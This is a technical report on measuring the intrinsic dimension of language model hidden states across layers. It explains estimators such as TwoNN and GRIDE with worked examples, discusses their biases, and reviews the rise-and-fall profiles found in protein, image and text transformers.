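# Intrinsic dimension of language model representations across layers

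## What is intrinsic dimension, and which points in a language model does it describe?

The intrinsic dimension (ID) of a set of points is the number of independent coordinates needed to describe the set locally. A large language model, a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from what came before, turns every text into long lists of numbers, each of which is a point in a space with thousands of coordinates. Estimates of the ID of these points at each stage of the model's processing are far below the number of coordinates, and they usually rise in the early or middle stages and fall afterwards. Researchers disagree about what the rise and fall means, partly because studies that use the same term have measured different sets of points.

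### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model processes text as tokens, the words and word fragments in its fixed vocabulary. An embedding table first assigns each token a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. All the language models discussed here are transformers, in which each layer has two parts. In the usual order, described in *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025), self-attention mixes information from other positions into each position's vector, and a feed-forward network then transforms each vector on its own.

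Both parts add their output to the existing vector, and the running sum is called the residual stream. A token's vector in the stream after a given layer is its hidden state, or representation, at that layer. The vector has the same number of coordinates at every layer. Qwen3-8B, the main model in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026), has 36 layers and 4,096 coordinates per vector, so a text of 20 tokens gives 20 points in a 4,096-dimensional space after each layer. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into one score for every entry in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

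Most of the models discussed here are causal, or autoregressive, meaning that each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. Its hidden state therefore doesn't depend on later ones.

### Ambient, intrinsic and linear dimension

A thin wire curled through a room has three kinds of dimension. Fixing a point in the room takes three numbers, so the ambient dimension is 3. Fixing a point on the wire takes only one, the distance along the wire from its end, so the intrinsic dimension (ID) is 1. The linear dimension is 3 because no straight line or flat sheet contains the whole wire. In a language model, the ambient dimension is the number of coordinates in a hidden state, and the ID is the number that would be enough to locate a hidden state if the coordinates could follow the bends in the set of hidden states.

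There are several ways to make this exact. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, work mainly with the pointwise dimension. Take a point x, draw a ball of radius r around it, and write μ(B(x, r)) for the share of the data that falls inside. Then

d(x) = lim (r → 0) log μ(B(x, r)) / log r.

The share inside the ball shrinks in proportion to r to the power d, where d is the dimension. Halving the radius leaves half the length of the wire inside, a quarter of the area of a sheet of paper, or an eighth of the volume of a solid block. The definition takes the limit as the radius approaches zero, but a finite sample runs out of points long before that, so researchers can only report an estimated ID. The estimate also depends on the size of the ball. Under a magnifying glass, the wire is a solid three-dimensional cylinder, and from across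 the room, a dense tangle of it looks like a filled ball. It looks one-dimensional only at distances in between.

Linear dimension is simpler to calculate. Principal component analysis finds the straight directions along which a cloud of points varies most and ranks them by variance. In *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, Cheng and Antonello (2024) count the fewest directions that cover 99 per cent of the variance. They also compute the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², where λᵢ is the variance along direction i. This ratio equals n when the variance is split equally among n directions and drops towards 1 when a single direction dominates. Cheng and Antonello expect the linear dimension to be no smaller than the ID, because a curved surface of a given dimension needs at least that many straight directions to contain it, but the linear dimension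 can be much larger, as with the wire.

Interest in the ID rests on the manifold hypothesis. A manifold is a smooth, possibly curved surface of any dimension, and the hypothesis is that many high-dimensional datasets, such as images and texts, lie on or near a manifold of much lower dimension. Schulte and Rügamer note that many researchers credit part of deep learning's success to this, since a network that can adapt to a few underlying dimensions avoids the rapid growth in data requirements that comes with thousands of dimensions. They also note that the hypothesis remains contested. In one variant, the data lie on several disconnected manifolds. For images, they cite Brown and colleagues (2023), who found that the estimated ID differs between classes, so a single estimate for the whole dataset hides these differences.

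Estimates for language models fit the hypothesis, at least in rough size. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) reports IDs on the order of ten in five models with 4,096 coordinates each. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) reports the same gap between ID and number of coordinates in six models, all with more than 3,500 coordinates. Common estimators underestimate ID when the true value is high, so the real gap may be narrower.

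### One point per text, or one point per token

Intrinsic dimension (ID) is a property of a set of points, so "the ID of layer 12" has no meaning until someone chooses the points. Schulte and Rügamer remark that an image network maps each image to one representation per layer, and the researcher estimates the ID over the image collection. A text of 20 tokens gives 20 representations per layer, so the researcher has to decide how to form the set of points from them.

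Most studies reduce each text to a single vector and collect the vectors of many texts into an across-prompt cloud (a prompt is the text that a model receives). Cheng and colleagues drew 50,000 sequences of 20 words from each of three collections (a corpus of books, Wikipedia articles, and a broad mixture of sources called the Pile) and divided them into batches of 10,000. Each batch gives one cloud of 10,000 points per layer, and each cloud gives one ID estimate. The ID profile is the plot of these estimates against depth. It describes how the model's representations vary from text to text.

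In causal models, the vector used to represent a text is usually the hidden state of its last token. Cheng and colleagues give two reasons for this choice. Attention runs only backwards, so the last token's state is the only one that can contain information about the whole sequence. It is also the only one that the model decodes to predict what comes after the text. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) uses the last token for a related reason, which is that the model produces its answer from that position when the text poses a question.

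Using the last token has a drawback, because it is a particular word as well as a summary of what precedes it. Cheng and colleagues end each sequence at the twentieth word, whether or not a sentence ends there, so the mixture of final words in the cloud depends on the corpus. Osman and colleagues instead end each text at a target word they chose, after three full sentences of context, to control that mixture.

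The alternative is to average the hidden states of all the tokens. Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) did this in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, which mostly studies transformers for proteins and images. Their protein models learn by filling in masked tokens from the context on both sides, so the last position has no more context than any other. Averaging also puts sequences of different lengths into one space, so that the distances between them are meaningful, and it saves computation. Even in their smallest image model, the full representation of each of the 90,000 images would have had more than half a million coordinates.

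Valeriani and colleagues tested whether averaging distorts the result, using a convolutional image network. The averaged representations had a lower ID, especially in the first layers, but the profile kept its hump. This offers some reassurance about the shape of a profile but none about its height. The test also did not involve a transformer or text. Cheng and colleagues list the difference between averaged and last-token vectors as one possible reason why their findings on abstraction differ from those of Valeriani and colleagues.

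A within-prompt cloud consists of the hidden states of the tokens in a single text at one layer. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) took 2,244 texts from the Pile, cut each to its first 1,024 tokens, and estimated one ID per text and per layer from the 1,024 hidden states. They chose this approach because the transformer can be modeled as a system of interacting particles, in which each token's movement from layer to layer depends on the positions of all the tokens in the same text. Last tokens gathered from thousands of unrelated texts never interact, so their geometry cannot describe that process directly. The within-prompt method needs fairly long texts, since the estimates become reliable only at about 500 tokens. *Bridging the Dimensional Chasm* (2025) also criticizes most earlier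 work for overlooking the tokens within a sequence.

The two clouds have different IDs, which Viswanathan and colleagues estimate at roughly 40 across prompts and 10 within one. The same change can also raise one ID and lower the other, which is a bigger problem for speaking of "the" ID of a layer. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words of their corpora, which destroys grammar and sense but keeps the word frequencies, the across-prompt ID fell. When Viswanathan and colleagues shuffled the tokens inside each text, the within-prompt ID rose. They then built both kinds of cloud from the same 2,244 texts and found both effects again, so a difference between corpora is not the cause. Their explanation is less settled, because they write in one passage that weak similarity of meaning among last tokens raises the across-prompt ID and in another that it lowers it.

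Some clouds mix the two kinds. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) pools the hidden states behind up to 30 generated tokens for each of 50 school mathematics problems, giving at most 1,500 points that vary both between problems and along each answer. The ID of such a cloud is not comparable with the ID of either other kind. The labels in the literature are also not always reliable. Viswanathan and colleagues count Valeriani and colleagues among the last-token studies, although that study averages over tokens.

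### Probes, transfer and surprisal

To connect intrinsic dimension with something like abstraction, researchers need a separate measure of what a layer's representations contain. The standard tool is the probe, a small classifier that learns to predict a property of a text from one layer's hidden states while the language model stays unchanged. Cheng and colleagues trained a separate probe for each property at each layer. Two of their tasks test for surface features of a sentence, namely its length and which words occur in it. The others test for syntax or meaning, such as whether a sentence is well-formed, whether one of its words makes no sense in context, and whether two events come in a plausible order. High accuracy shows that a small classifier can extract the information from that layer, but not that the model uses it.

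Transfer is a practical version of the same test. Researchers train a simple classifier on one layer's representations to do a separate task, in this case judging whether a film review is favourable or whether a comment is toxic. Cheng and colleagues left the layers unchanged because further training might alter the ID they wanted to compare with performance. Valeriani and colleagues used no classifier and instead measured how many of a point's nearest neighbours share its label. This is a stricter test of the geometry, because texts or images of one kind must lie close together, not just on the same side of a boundary.

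Surprisal measures how well the model predicts. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a token with probability one half has a surprisal of 0.69 and a token with probability one hundredth a surprisal of 4.6. The average over a text of N tokens is

−(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

and a lower average means better prediction. The quantity is also a code length. As Cheng and Antonello point out, training a model to predict the next token amounts to minimising the number of bits needed to record the text with the model's help. This is compression in the coding sense. Representations that occupy few dimensions are compressed in a geometric sense, and whether the two go together is a matter for measurement.

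The choice of cloud limits how many pairs of ID and surprisal a study can compare. An across-prompt cloud yields one ID for a whole corpus, so Cheng and colleagues had fifteen pairs from five models and three corpora. Viswanathan and colleagues had one ID per text, which gave them 2,244 pairs for each model.

### The intrinsic dimension of parameter space

A second body of work uses the term for something else. Fine-tuning is the further training of a finished model on a particular task, and it normally adjusts all the model's parameters (its internal weights), often hundreds of millions of them. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, asked how few adjustable numbers would do. They froze the original weights θ₀ and trained only a short vector θ_d of d numbers, which a fixed random projection P spreads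 over all the weights:

θ = θ₀ + P(θ_d).

They repeated the training with different values of d and took the smallest one that reached 90 per cent of the score of full fine-tuning. On a task of recognising paraphrases, RoBERTa-Large needed 207 numbers, while the older and smaller BERT-Base needed 1,608. These figures are upper bounds because a random projection is a crude way to choose directions.

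Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, followed this approach but restricted the trainable weights differently. They kept the model fixed and varied the style of the worked solutions it trained on. A four-billion-parameter model learning school mathematics needed 533 million trainable parameters to reach a set accuracy with terse, equation-style solutions, but only 3.9 million with explanations of one or two sentences.

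Parameter-space ID is a property of a task and a model together. It isn't measured on hidden states and has no profile across layers. Confusing it with the ID of representations can reverse the meaning of a finding. Aghajanyan and colleagues trained a RoBERTa model from scratch and found that the parameter-space ID of downstream tasks fell steadily during training. Cheng and colleagues found that the ID of representations in another model, Pythia, grew as it was trained. The rest of this report is about the ID of representations unless parameter space is mentioned.

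Aghajanyan and colleagues interpret the intrinsic dimension (ID) they measured as a description length, the amount of information needed to specify a task to a model that already has general knowledge of language. A similar idea motivates much of the interest in the ID of representations. Some hold that understanding is compression, or finding a few regularities that explain many particulars, and on that view a falling ID might be a sign of understanding inside the model. The rival possibilities are that abstraction arises where the dimension is highest, and that the rise and fall comes from the estimator or the sampled text.

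## How is the dimension estimated from a finite sample?

Intrinsic dimension (ID) is a property of the distribution that produced the points, not of the finite sample. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues, 2025) points out that a sufficiently winding curve can pass through every point of any dataset, so one coordinate would always be enough to describe the sample. Inferring the distribution's dimension therefore requires some assumption about what it looks like close up. The estimators most common in work on language models treat the points in a small enough neighbourhood as scattered at random, with constant density, over a flat patch of d dimensions. The number of points within a distance r then grows in proportion to r^d, so d can be estimated from the distances between a point and its neighbours.

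### TwoNN

The simplest of these estimators is TwoNN, which Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, introduced. It uses only two distances per point: r₁ to the nearest neighbour and r₂ to the second nearest. Exactly one other point lies closer than r₂, and under constant density it is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂. Shrinking the radius of a d-dimensional ball by a factor x leaves a share x^(−d) of its volume, so this is the chance that the nearest neighbour lies closer than r₂/x. The ratio μ = r₂/r₁ therefore obeys

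P(μ > x) = x^(−d), for x > 1.

Facco and colleagues derive the same law from the volumes of the shells between successive neighbours. The density does not appear in the law, so crowded and sparse regions produce the same distribution of ratios, provided that the density hardly changes between a point and its second neighbour.

The law also implies that the logarithm of μ has an average of 1/d. Averaging the log ratios over N points and inverting the result gives the estimate:

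d̂ = N / Σ ln μᵢ.

Suppose five points have the ratios 1.05, 1.10, 1.02, 1.20 and 1.08. The logarithms of these ratios add up to 0.423, so the estimated dimension is 5 / 0.423, or about 11.8.

Five points are far too few for a reliable estimate. Leaving out the ratio 1.20 moves the estimate from 11.8 to 16.6. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) gives an unbiased version with N − 1 in place of N, which yields 9.5 here. It also gives a formula for the confidence interval, which at the 95 per cent level runs from about 4 to 24 for these five ratios. If the five points were the whole dataset, the estimate would also be geometrically impossible, because five points always fit into a flat space of four dimensions. The formula doesn't check for this because it uses only distances.

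The standard error of the unbiased estimator is d/√(N − 2), which is 58 per cent of d for five points and 1 per cent for the 10,000 points in a typical across-prompt cloud. This includes only random sampling error, not errors that arise because the surface bends or the density varies within the neighbourhood.

Facco and colleagues fit a line instead of taking the average. If F(μ) is the share of ratios below μ, then −ln(1 − F(μ)) plotted against ln μ should form a straight line through the origin with slope d. They drop the largest 10 per cent of the ratios before fitting, because a few extreme values can tilt the line. On 2,500 points from a 20-dimensional distribution with many outliers, the slope was 6.05 with all the ratios and 22.16 without the largest 10 per cent. On a uniform 14-dimensional cube, the slope barely changed, from 14.09 to 13.91, but this was an easy case because they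 had joined the cube's opposite faces so that it had no edges.

### Maximum likelihood and GRIDE

Levina and Bickel's maximum-likelihood estimator (2004) applies the same reasoning to k neighbours. Write T_j(x) for the distance from a point x to its j-th nearest neighbour. Given the distance to the k-th, the k − 1 nearer points are scattered evenly through the ball, and the value of d that makes their distances most probable is

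d̂_k(x) = [ (1/(k − 1)) Σ ln( T_k(x) / T_j(x) ) ]^(−1), with j running from 1 to k − 1.

Binnie and colleagues report that dividing by k − 2 instead of k − 1 removes the bias for large samples and neighbourhoods, and that the variance is then d²/(k − 3). With 20 neighbours, the estimate at a single point is therefore uncertain by about a quarter of its value. Researchers reduce this uncertainty by averaging over all the points.

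The result depends on how the local estimates are averaged. Levina and Bickel took the ordinary mean, but MacKay and Ghahramani showed in 2005 that maximizing the likelihood of the whole dataset gives the harmonic mean, which averages the inverses and then inverts the result. With k = 2, the five ratios above give individual estimates between 5.5 and 50.5. Their ordinary mean is 20, and their harmonic mean is 11.8, which matches the TwoNN formula. In this sense, TwoNN is the maximum likelihood estimate with the smallest possible k. Binnie and colleagues found that the ordinary mean is highly inaccurate in small neighbourhoods, where a single near-tie between two distances can produce a very large local estimate.

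Much of the work on language models uses a third estimator, the Generalized Ratios Intrinsic Dimension Estimator (GRIDE), from the paper by Denti and colleagues. GRIDE keeps one ratio per point but takes it between more distant neighbours, usually the 2k-th and the k-th. For μ = r₂ₖ/rₖ, the probability density is

f(μ) = d (μ^d − 1)^(k − 1) / [ B(k, k) μ^((2k − 1)d + 1) ], for μ > 1,

where B is the Beta function, which here only makes the total probability equal to one. With k = 1 the expression reduces to d μ^(−d − 1), the density behind TwoNN. For the 2k-to-k ratio with larger k, no formula gives the best d directly, so a computer searches for the value that makes the observed ratios most probable.

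A ball that reaches the 2k-th neighbour of a point holds about twice as many points as one that reaches the k-th, so its radius should be larger by a factor of about 2^(1/d), where d is the intrinsic dimension. This is an increase of about 41 per cent in two dimensions and 7 per cent in ten.

Each ratio is also more informative when k is large. Denti and colleagues show that the logarithm of the ratio is a sum of independent random terms with means 1/(kd), 1/((k + 1)d) and so on up to 1/((2k − 1)d). A single log ratio therefore has a standard deviation equal to its mean at k = 1, but only about 18 per cent of its mean at k = 32. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) plots the resulting curves for dimensions 1, 2, 5 and 10, and they overlap less as k grows, which makes the dimensions easier to tell apart. However, a larger k requires a stronger assumption,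 because the density has to be roughly constant out to the 2k-th neighbour.

Maximum likelihood with a large k has the same drawback, and it also includes the shortest distances, which measurement noise distorts most. GRIDE leaves these out and uses only two distances per point, so neighbouring points share fewer measurements. This matters because all these estimators assume that the ratios at different points are independent, which is false when neighbourhoods overlap.

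### Choosing the neighbourhood scale

The estimate can change greatly with k, which sets the neighbourhood scale. Denti and colleagues placed 5,000 points along a three-dimensional spiral and added a little random noise to each coordinate. One number is enough to specify a position on the spiral, so the true ID is 1. TwoNN gave 2.99 because, at the distance of the second neighbour, the noise spread the points in all three dimensions.

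Large neighbourhoods cause different errors, because the surface bends within them, the density varies, and some of them extend past the edge of the data. Binnie and colleagues tested maximum likelihood on 2,500 points from each of two six-dimensional shapes without edges, a sphere and the set of all rotations of four-dimensional space, with k between 4 and 50. As k grew, the estimate settled below six on the sphere and above six on the rotations, so the error at large scales has no consistent direction. *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* (2024) describes the choice of neighbourhood size as a trade-off between robustness to noise and constant density, and proposes a separate size for each point.

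The usual remedy is scale analysis, which means computing the estimate at many scales and looking for a plateau where it stays about the same. Facco and colleagues demonstrated this on 50,000 points from a flat plane with faint noise in 20 further directions. TwoNN has no k to adjust, so they enlarged the neighbourhoods by thinning out the sample. With around 1,000 points, the estimate levelled off at 2, the dimension of the plane. With more points, the neighbours were closer together and the noise pushed the estimate up. With very few, it fell towards 1, since two points always lie on a line. GRIDE makes thinning unnecessary because raising k enlarges the neighbourhoods while keeping all the data. Cheng and colleagues give this as their reason for preferring it to TwoNN.

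Finding the plateau involves judgement. Cheng and colleagues plotted the estimate against k and chose k by eye. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) also looks for a stable range, and lists the k selected for each model and training checkpoint. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026), which also applies GRIDE to language model layers, states that a correct answer requires estimates at several neighbourhood sizes. Schulte and Rügamer instead averaged the estimates at six scales, from the ratio of the second to the first neighbour distance up to the ratio of the 64th to the 32nd.

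These procedures measure slightly different things. Using a plateau is meant to exclude the scales where noise or curvature dominates, while averaging includes them all. A dataset may also have no plateau or several. The tangled wire from the previous section would have three, at dimensions 3, 1 and 3, each correct at its own scale.

### Linear measures

Linear measures are computed from the whole cloud of points rather than from neighbourhoods. They all start from the variances λᵢ (the eigenvalues) that principal component analysis finds, and differ only in how they turn these into one number.

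Suppose a cloud of points has variances 4, 1 and 1 along its principal directions. The first direction holds two thirds of the total variance, and the first two hold five sixths. The linear dimension is therefore 2 at a threshold of 80 per cent and 3 at a threshold of 99 per cent. The participation ratio, which needs no threshold, is (4 + 1 + 1)²/(4² + 1² + 1²) = 36/18 = 2.

Matrix-based entropy measures how evenly the variance is spread. Schulte and Rügamer compute the version known as von Neumann entropy. They subtract the mean from the hidden states, place them as the rows of a matrix Z, and form the Gram matrix ZZᵀ, which contains the inner product of every pair of hidden states. Dividing this matrix by its trace (the sum of its diagonal entries) gives it eigenvalues pᵢ that add up to 1, and the entropy is

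S = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

When the data are centred like this, the pᵢ are the shares of variance λᵢ/Σλᵢ. The entropy S is 0 if one direction holds all the variance and ln n if n directions share it equally. In the example, the shares are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, so the entropy is 0.87 and the effective number of directions, e^S, is 2.4. The participation ratio, 1/Σpᵢ², is lower, at 2, because squaring gives more weight to the largest share. Without centring, a cloud far from the origin would have one large eigenvalue that reflects its position rather than its spread.

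Linear and nonlinear methods can give different dimensions for the same data. For example, a Swiss roll is a flat sheet rolled into a spiral. Using 2,500 points on such a roll, Facco and colleagues obtained a TwoNN estimate of 2.01, close to the sheet's dimension of 2. Principal component analysis gives 3, because the points vary in two directions across the spiral and one along its axis.

The gap can be much larger. A closed curve with the 20 coordinates cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, up to cos 10t and sin 10t, has an ID of 1, because one number, t, fixes a point on it. But if t is spread evenly from 0 to 2π, the variance is the same in all 20 directions, so the 99 per cent threshold, the participation ratio and e^S all equal 20.

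A linear estimate can also be lower than the ID. A solid ellipsoid with variances 4, 1 and 1 has an ID of 3 but a participation ratio of 2. Cheng and Antonello's expectation that the linear dimension is at least as large as the ID therefore holds when every direction is counted fully, but not for measures that give weaker directions less weight. The gap between a linear and a nonlinear estimate does not by itself measure how curved the data are.

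Principal component analysis can also be applied to one small neighbourhood at a time, where it estimates the dimension of the flat patch that best fits the points. The result depends heavily on the rule for separating large variances from small ones. Binnie and colleagues compared eight such rules on 5,000 points, using 80 neighbours for each point. On a ten-dimensional sphere, the estimates ranged from 1.0 to 10.5. On a 70-dimensional cube, they ranged from 1.0 to 55.2, and the participation ratio gave 32.2. A local analysis with k neighbours cannot return more than k dimensions, because the neighbours span at most k directions from the central point.

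### Underestimation in high dimensions

Neighbour-based estimators usually underestimate the dimension, and the error grows as the true dimension rises. Schulte and Rügamer tested TwoNN and maximum likelihood with 20 neighbours on points drawn uniformly from solid balls of various dimensions, using 20 datasets of 5,000 points for each dimension. Both estimates fell further below the true value as the dimension rose, and changing the number of neighbours did not fix this. In a second test, they kept the true dimension at 50 and varied the number of coordinates. This had little effect, so the bias comes from the high true dimension rather than the number of coordinates.

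Binnie and colleagues reached a similar result with a wider range of methods and shapes. They used between 625 and 5,000 points and tried many settings for each estimator. Most estimators worked well in low dimensions but poorly above about six, and they tended to underestimate the dimension even with the best setting for each dataset. Adding points usually improved the estimates, but slowly.

A sample of ordinary size cannot fill a high-dimensional space. If 5,000 points are spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball of radius 1, a smaller ball of radius r around the centre can be expected to contain one of them once its share of the volume, r^d, reaches 1/5,000. This happens at a radius of 0.014 in two dimensions, 0.43 in ten, and 0.84 in 50. A neighbourhood that reaches most of the way to the edge isn't local in any useful sense. Bringing the nearest neighbour to within a tenth of the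 full ball's radius takes about 10^d points, which is 100 in two dimensions and ten billion in ten.

The estimates are too low because of the edge of the data. Sparse data alone would explain why the estimates are unreliable, but not why they are low. In a 50-dimensional ball, only 0.5 per cent of the volume lies within nine tenths of the radius from the centre, so nearly every point is close to the surface. As a neighbourhood of radius r around such a point expands, part of it extends into empty space, so the number of points it contains grows more slowly than r^d, where d is the true dimension, just as it would if the dimension were lower.

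The ratios also become harder to tell apart as the dimension grows. Denti and colleagues note that the average ratio in TwoNN is d/(d − 1), which is 1.11 in ten dimensions and 1.01 in a hundred. If a flaw in the data adds 0.01 to every log ratio, TwoNN estimates a true dimension of 10 as 9.1 and a true dimension of 100 as 50.

Estimators can also overestimate the dimension. Binnie and colleagues found frequent overestimates on sets of rotations. They also note that for some shapes, such as a long tube whose cross-section is a high-dimensional sphere, the share of volume near the edge does not grow with the dimension. Facco and colleagues report that TwoNN overestimates on cubes with real edges and on Gaussian clouds. They attribute this to sharp boundaries, which the survey gives as a cause of underestimation. Some methods multiply the estimate by a correction factor calculated from artificial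 data. Binnie and colleagues warn that this works only if the real data resemble the artificial data, and nobody knows the true shape of a cloud of hidden states.

Denti and colleagues recommend treating high estimates as lower bounds. For language models, across-prompt estimates run into the tens, above the range in which the survey found most estimators accurate, and a lower bound of 40 cannot by itself show that the true ID is far below 4,096. Claims about the shape of an ID profile can rest on less accurate estimates, because a constant bias would cancel out between layers. A bias that grew with the true dimension would flatten the peak but leave it in the same layer, as long as the estimate still rose with the true dimension. Both arguments assume that the point clouds at different layers are alike in noise, density and edges. Schulte and Rügamer reject even the comparison between layers,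 citing a proof that the true ID cannot rise from one layer to the next.

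## How does the estimated dimension change from the first layer to the last?

The estimated ID, which may differ from the true ID, rises and falls between layers in most of the networks where researchers have measured it. Researchers first saw this in image classifiers. In 2019, Ansuini and colleagues found that the estimate rose over the early layers of convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, and fell over the later ones. Researchers now call this shape the hunchback. According to Valeriani and colleagues, the estimates at the end of those networks ranged from 13 to 24 and correlated with the classifiers' accuracy.

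Layers are hard to compare in a convolutional network because the number of coordinates changes with depth, ranging from roughly ten thousand to a million. A transformer keeps the same number throughout, which makes the comparison more reliable, as *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* points out. Cheng and colleagues credit Cai and colleagues (2021) with first identifying low-dimensional manifolds in the hidden states of language models. Cai and colleagues studied masked models, which learn by filling in missing words. Most later work builds on layer-by-layer curves from transformers for proteins and images.

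### Proteins and images

A protein language model treats a protein as a sentence whose words are amino acids. Valeriani and colleagues ran 25,299 proteins through three sizes of one such model, ESM-2. The estimated ID rose quickly in the first third of each network, to about 20 in the 35-million-parameter model, 25 in the 650-million-parameter model and 32 in the 3-billion-parameter model. It then fell to between 5 and 7, stayed there for more than half of the layers, and rose again at the end towards its value at the input. Valeriani and colleagues attribute the final rise to the training task, because recovering missing amino acids makes the last layers return to a detailed description of the input. Four other protein models had the same three phases.

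The peak grew with model size, but the plateau hardly changed, even though the number of coordinates rose from 480 to 2,560. An earlier analysis of aligned protein sequences, which used no neural network, gave dimensions between 6 and 12. This rough agreement is some evidence that the plateau reflects how much the proteins vary rather than the width of the network.

The image models were three sizes of Image GPT, which predicts a picture pixel by pixel. On 90,000 photographs, the estimate peaked at about 25, 28 and 32, again in order of size, and then dropped to about 22 at roughly 0.4 of the depth. In the two larger models, it then rose to a second, shallower peak near the end. The minimum of 22 is within the range that Ansuini and colleagues found at the end of image classifiers, although Image GPT was trained without class labels. The values at the two ends of the network are less reliable,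 because Valeriani and colleagues warn that differences in brightness and the pictures' reduced resolution can change them considerably.

They also tracked which points were each other's nearest neighbours. In the protein models, about half of a point's neighbours changed from one layer to the next over the first 40 per cent of the network, where the peak lies. On the plateau, the larger models kept over 90 per cent of them. The pattern was weaker in the image models, which kept about 70 per cent in the early layers and 90 per cent later. This measure doesn't use the dimension estimate, so the points reorganise around the peak even if the estimated ID is inaccurate.

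The same study includes a preliminary look at text. On sentences from film reviews, the estimated dimension in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 had three peaks and two minima, the first at about 30% of the way through the layers. GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, lacked the second peak seen in the image models.

### Five models and three corpora

Cheng and colleagues made the first broad set of measurements on text. They compared five causal models: Llama 3, Mistral, Pythia, OLMo and OPT. Each has between 6.5 and 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates per hidden state. They drew five batches of 10,000 last-token states from each of three corpora and used one batch for each estimate.

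The estimated ID was on the order of ten at every layer, but it changed a lot with depth. In four of the five models, a first peak began at about layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT, this peak was later and narrower, from about layer 17 to layer 23. All five models had another peak towards the end, which was usually smaller but in OLMo was as high as the first.

Where a peak starts and ends is partly a convention. Cheng and colleagues put the end at the first inflection point after the maximum, where the falling curve starts to level off. They put the start at the layer before the maximum where the estimate is about as high as it is at the peak's end.

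The corpus affected the height of the peak but hardly its position. Every model had its lowest estimates on the corpus of books, perhaps because lower-cased novels are the least similar to the models' training text. The results were very similar when Cheng and colleagues extended the sequences from 20 words to 128, using Pythia and OPT on the Pile.

The neighbourhood size, k, also made little difference within the range they tried. They used a k of about 32 in most cases, and halving or doubling it barely changed the values or the shape of the curves. However, GRIDE with k = 32 assumes that the density is constant out to the 64th neighbour. When Valeriani and colleagues tested this assumption on their protein and image data, it held on average only out to the sixth. Text may behave differently, but the heights of the peaks are less reliable than their positions.

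Studies also disagree about where the peaks and minima occur. A peak at layers 6 to 20 of a 32-layer model covers relative depths of about 0.2 to 0.6, but Valeriani and colleagues found the first minimum in Llama 2 70B at 0.3. The two studies used different models, texts and estimators, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear. The disagreement complicates the dispute over whether abstraction happens at the peak or in the lower-dimensional layers after it.

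Cheng and colleagues tested whether size matters by comparing Pythia models with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, whose representations have 2,560, 4,096 and 5,120 coordinates. All three had a similar profile, with a higher peak in the larger models. The peak rose much more from the smallest model to the middle one than from the middle one to the largest, and the increase was not proportional to the number of coordinates. This fits an earlier finding by some of the same researchers that the ID levels off as models get wider.

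### Shuffled text and untrained models

A hump could come from the transformer architecture, from the mix of words in the sample or from the estimator. To test this, Cheng and colleagues ran the same models on their shuffled corpora, which keep the word frequencies of the originals but not the grammar or meaning. The estimated ID stayed low in every layer of all five models, and the peak nearly vanished.

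With the same weights, number of points and estimator, the estimated ID thus showed a clear hump on ordinary text and almost none on shuffled text. That rules out the simplest alternative explanations, such as an estimator that returns a hump for any input. However, Cheng and colleagues chose k separately for the two kinds of text, which could be a flaw. On the corpus of books, for example, they used 32 for ordinary text in both Llama and OLMo, but 128 for shuffled text in Llama and 8 in OLMo. From ordinary to shuffled text, k went up in some cases and down in others, while the estimated ID fell in all of them, so the choice of k is unlikely to explain the result.

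The shuffled-text control is weaker evidence about meaning, because a model can predict almost nothing in shuffled text and its hidden states may depend mostly on the last word or two. The peak on ordinary text could therefore come from any use of context, including common word pairs, not only from analysis of the whole sentence. The result also holds only for across-prompt clouds, since shuffling the tokens within a single text raises the within-prompt ID.

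As another control, Cheng and colleagues estimated the profile at several Pythia checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The ID grew in every layer between the early checkpoints and the final one at step 143,000, and the curve became more peaked. They also state that untrained models have no peak, although the earliest checkpoint for which they list a neighbourhood scale, k, is step 512, after a little training. They used a k of only 4 there on two of the three corpora, compared with 32 or more later. Small neighbourhoods tend to inflate the estimate when the data are noisy, so the smaller k at the start probably did not create the growth.

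Valeriani and colleagues included a checkpoint from before training, at which the largest Image GPT had a flat profile. By step 130,000 of a million, it had a peak in the early layers. The minimum deepened and the second peak appeared only later. The 650-million-parameter protein model developed in a similar order. Its peak formed within the first 10,000 of 500,000 steps, while the rest of the network still looked much like an untrained one. The plateau then fell substantially between steps 10,000 and 30,000, and the estimate in the last layers rose towards its value at the input.

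Training therefore produces the hump in all three kinds of model, but its effect on the other layers differs. It lowered the estimated ID after the peak in the protein and image models but raised it at every layer in Pythia, so neither steady compression nor steady expansion describes training in all of these models.

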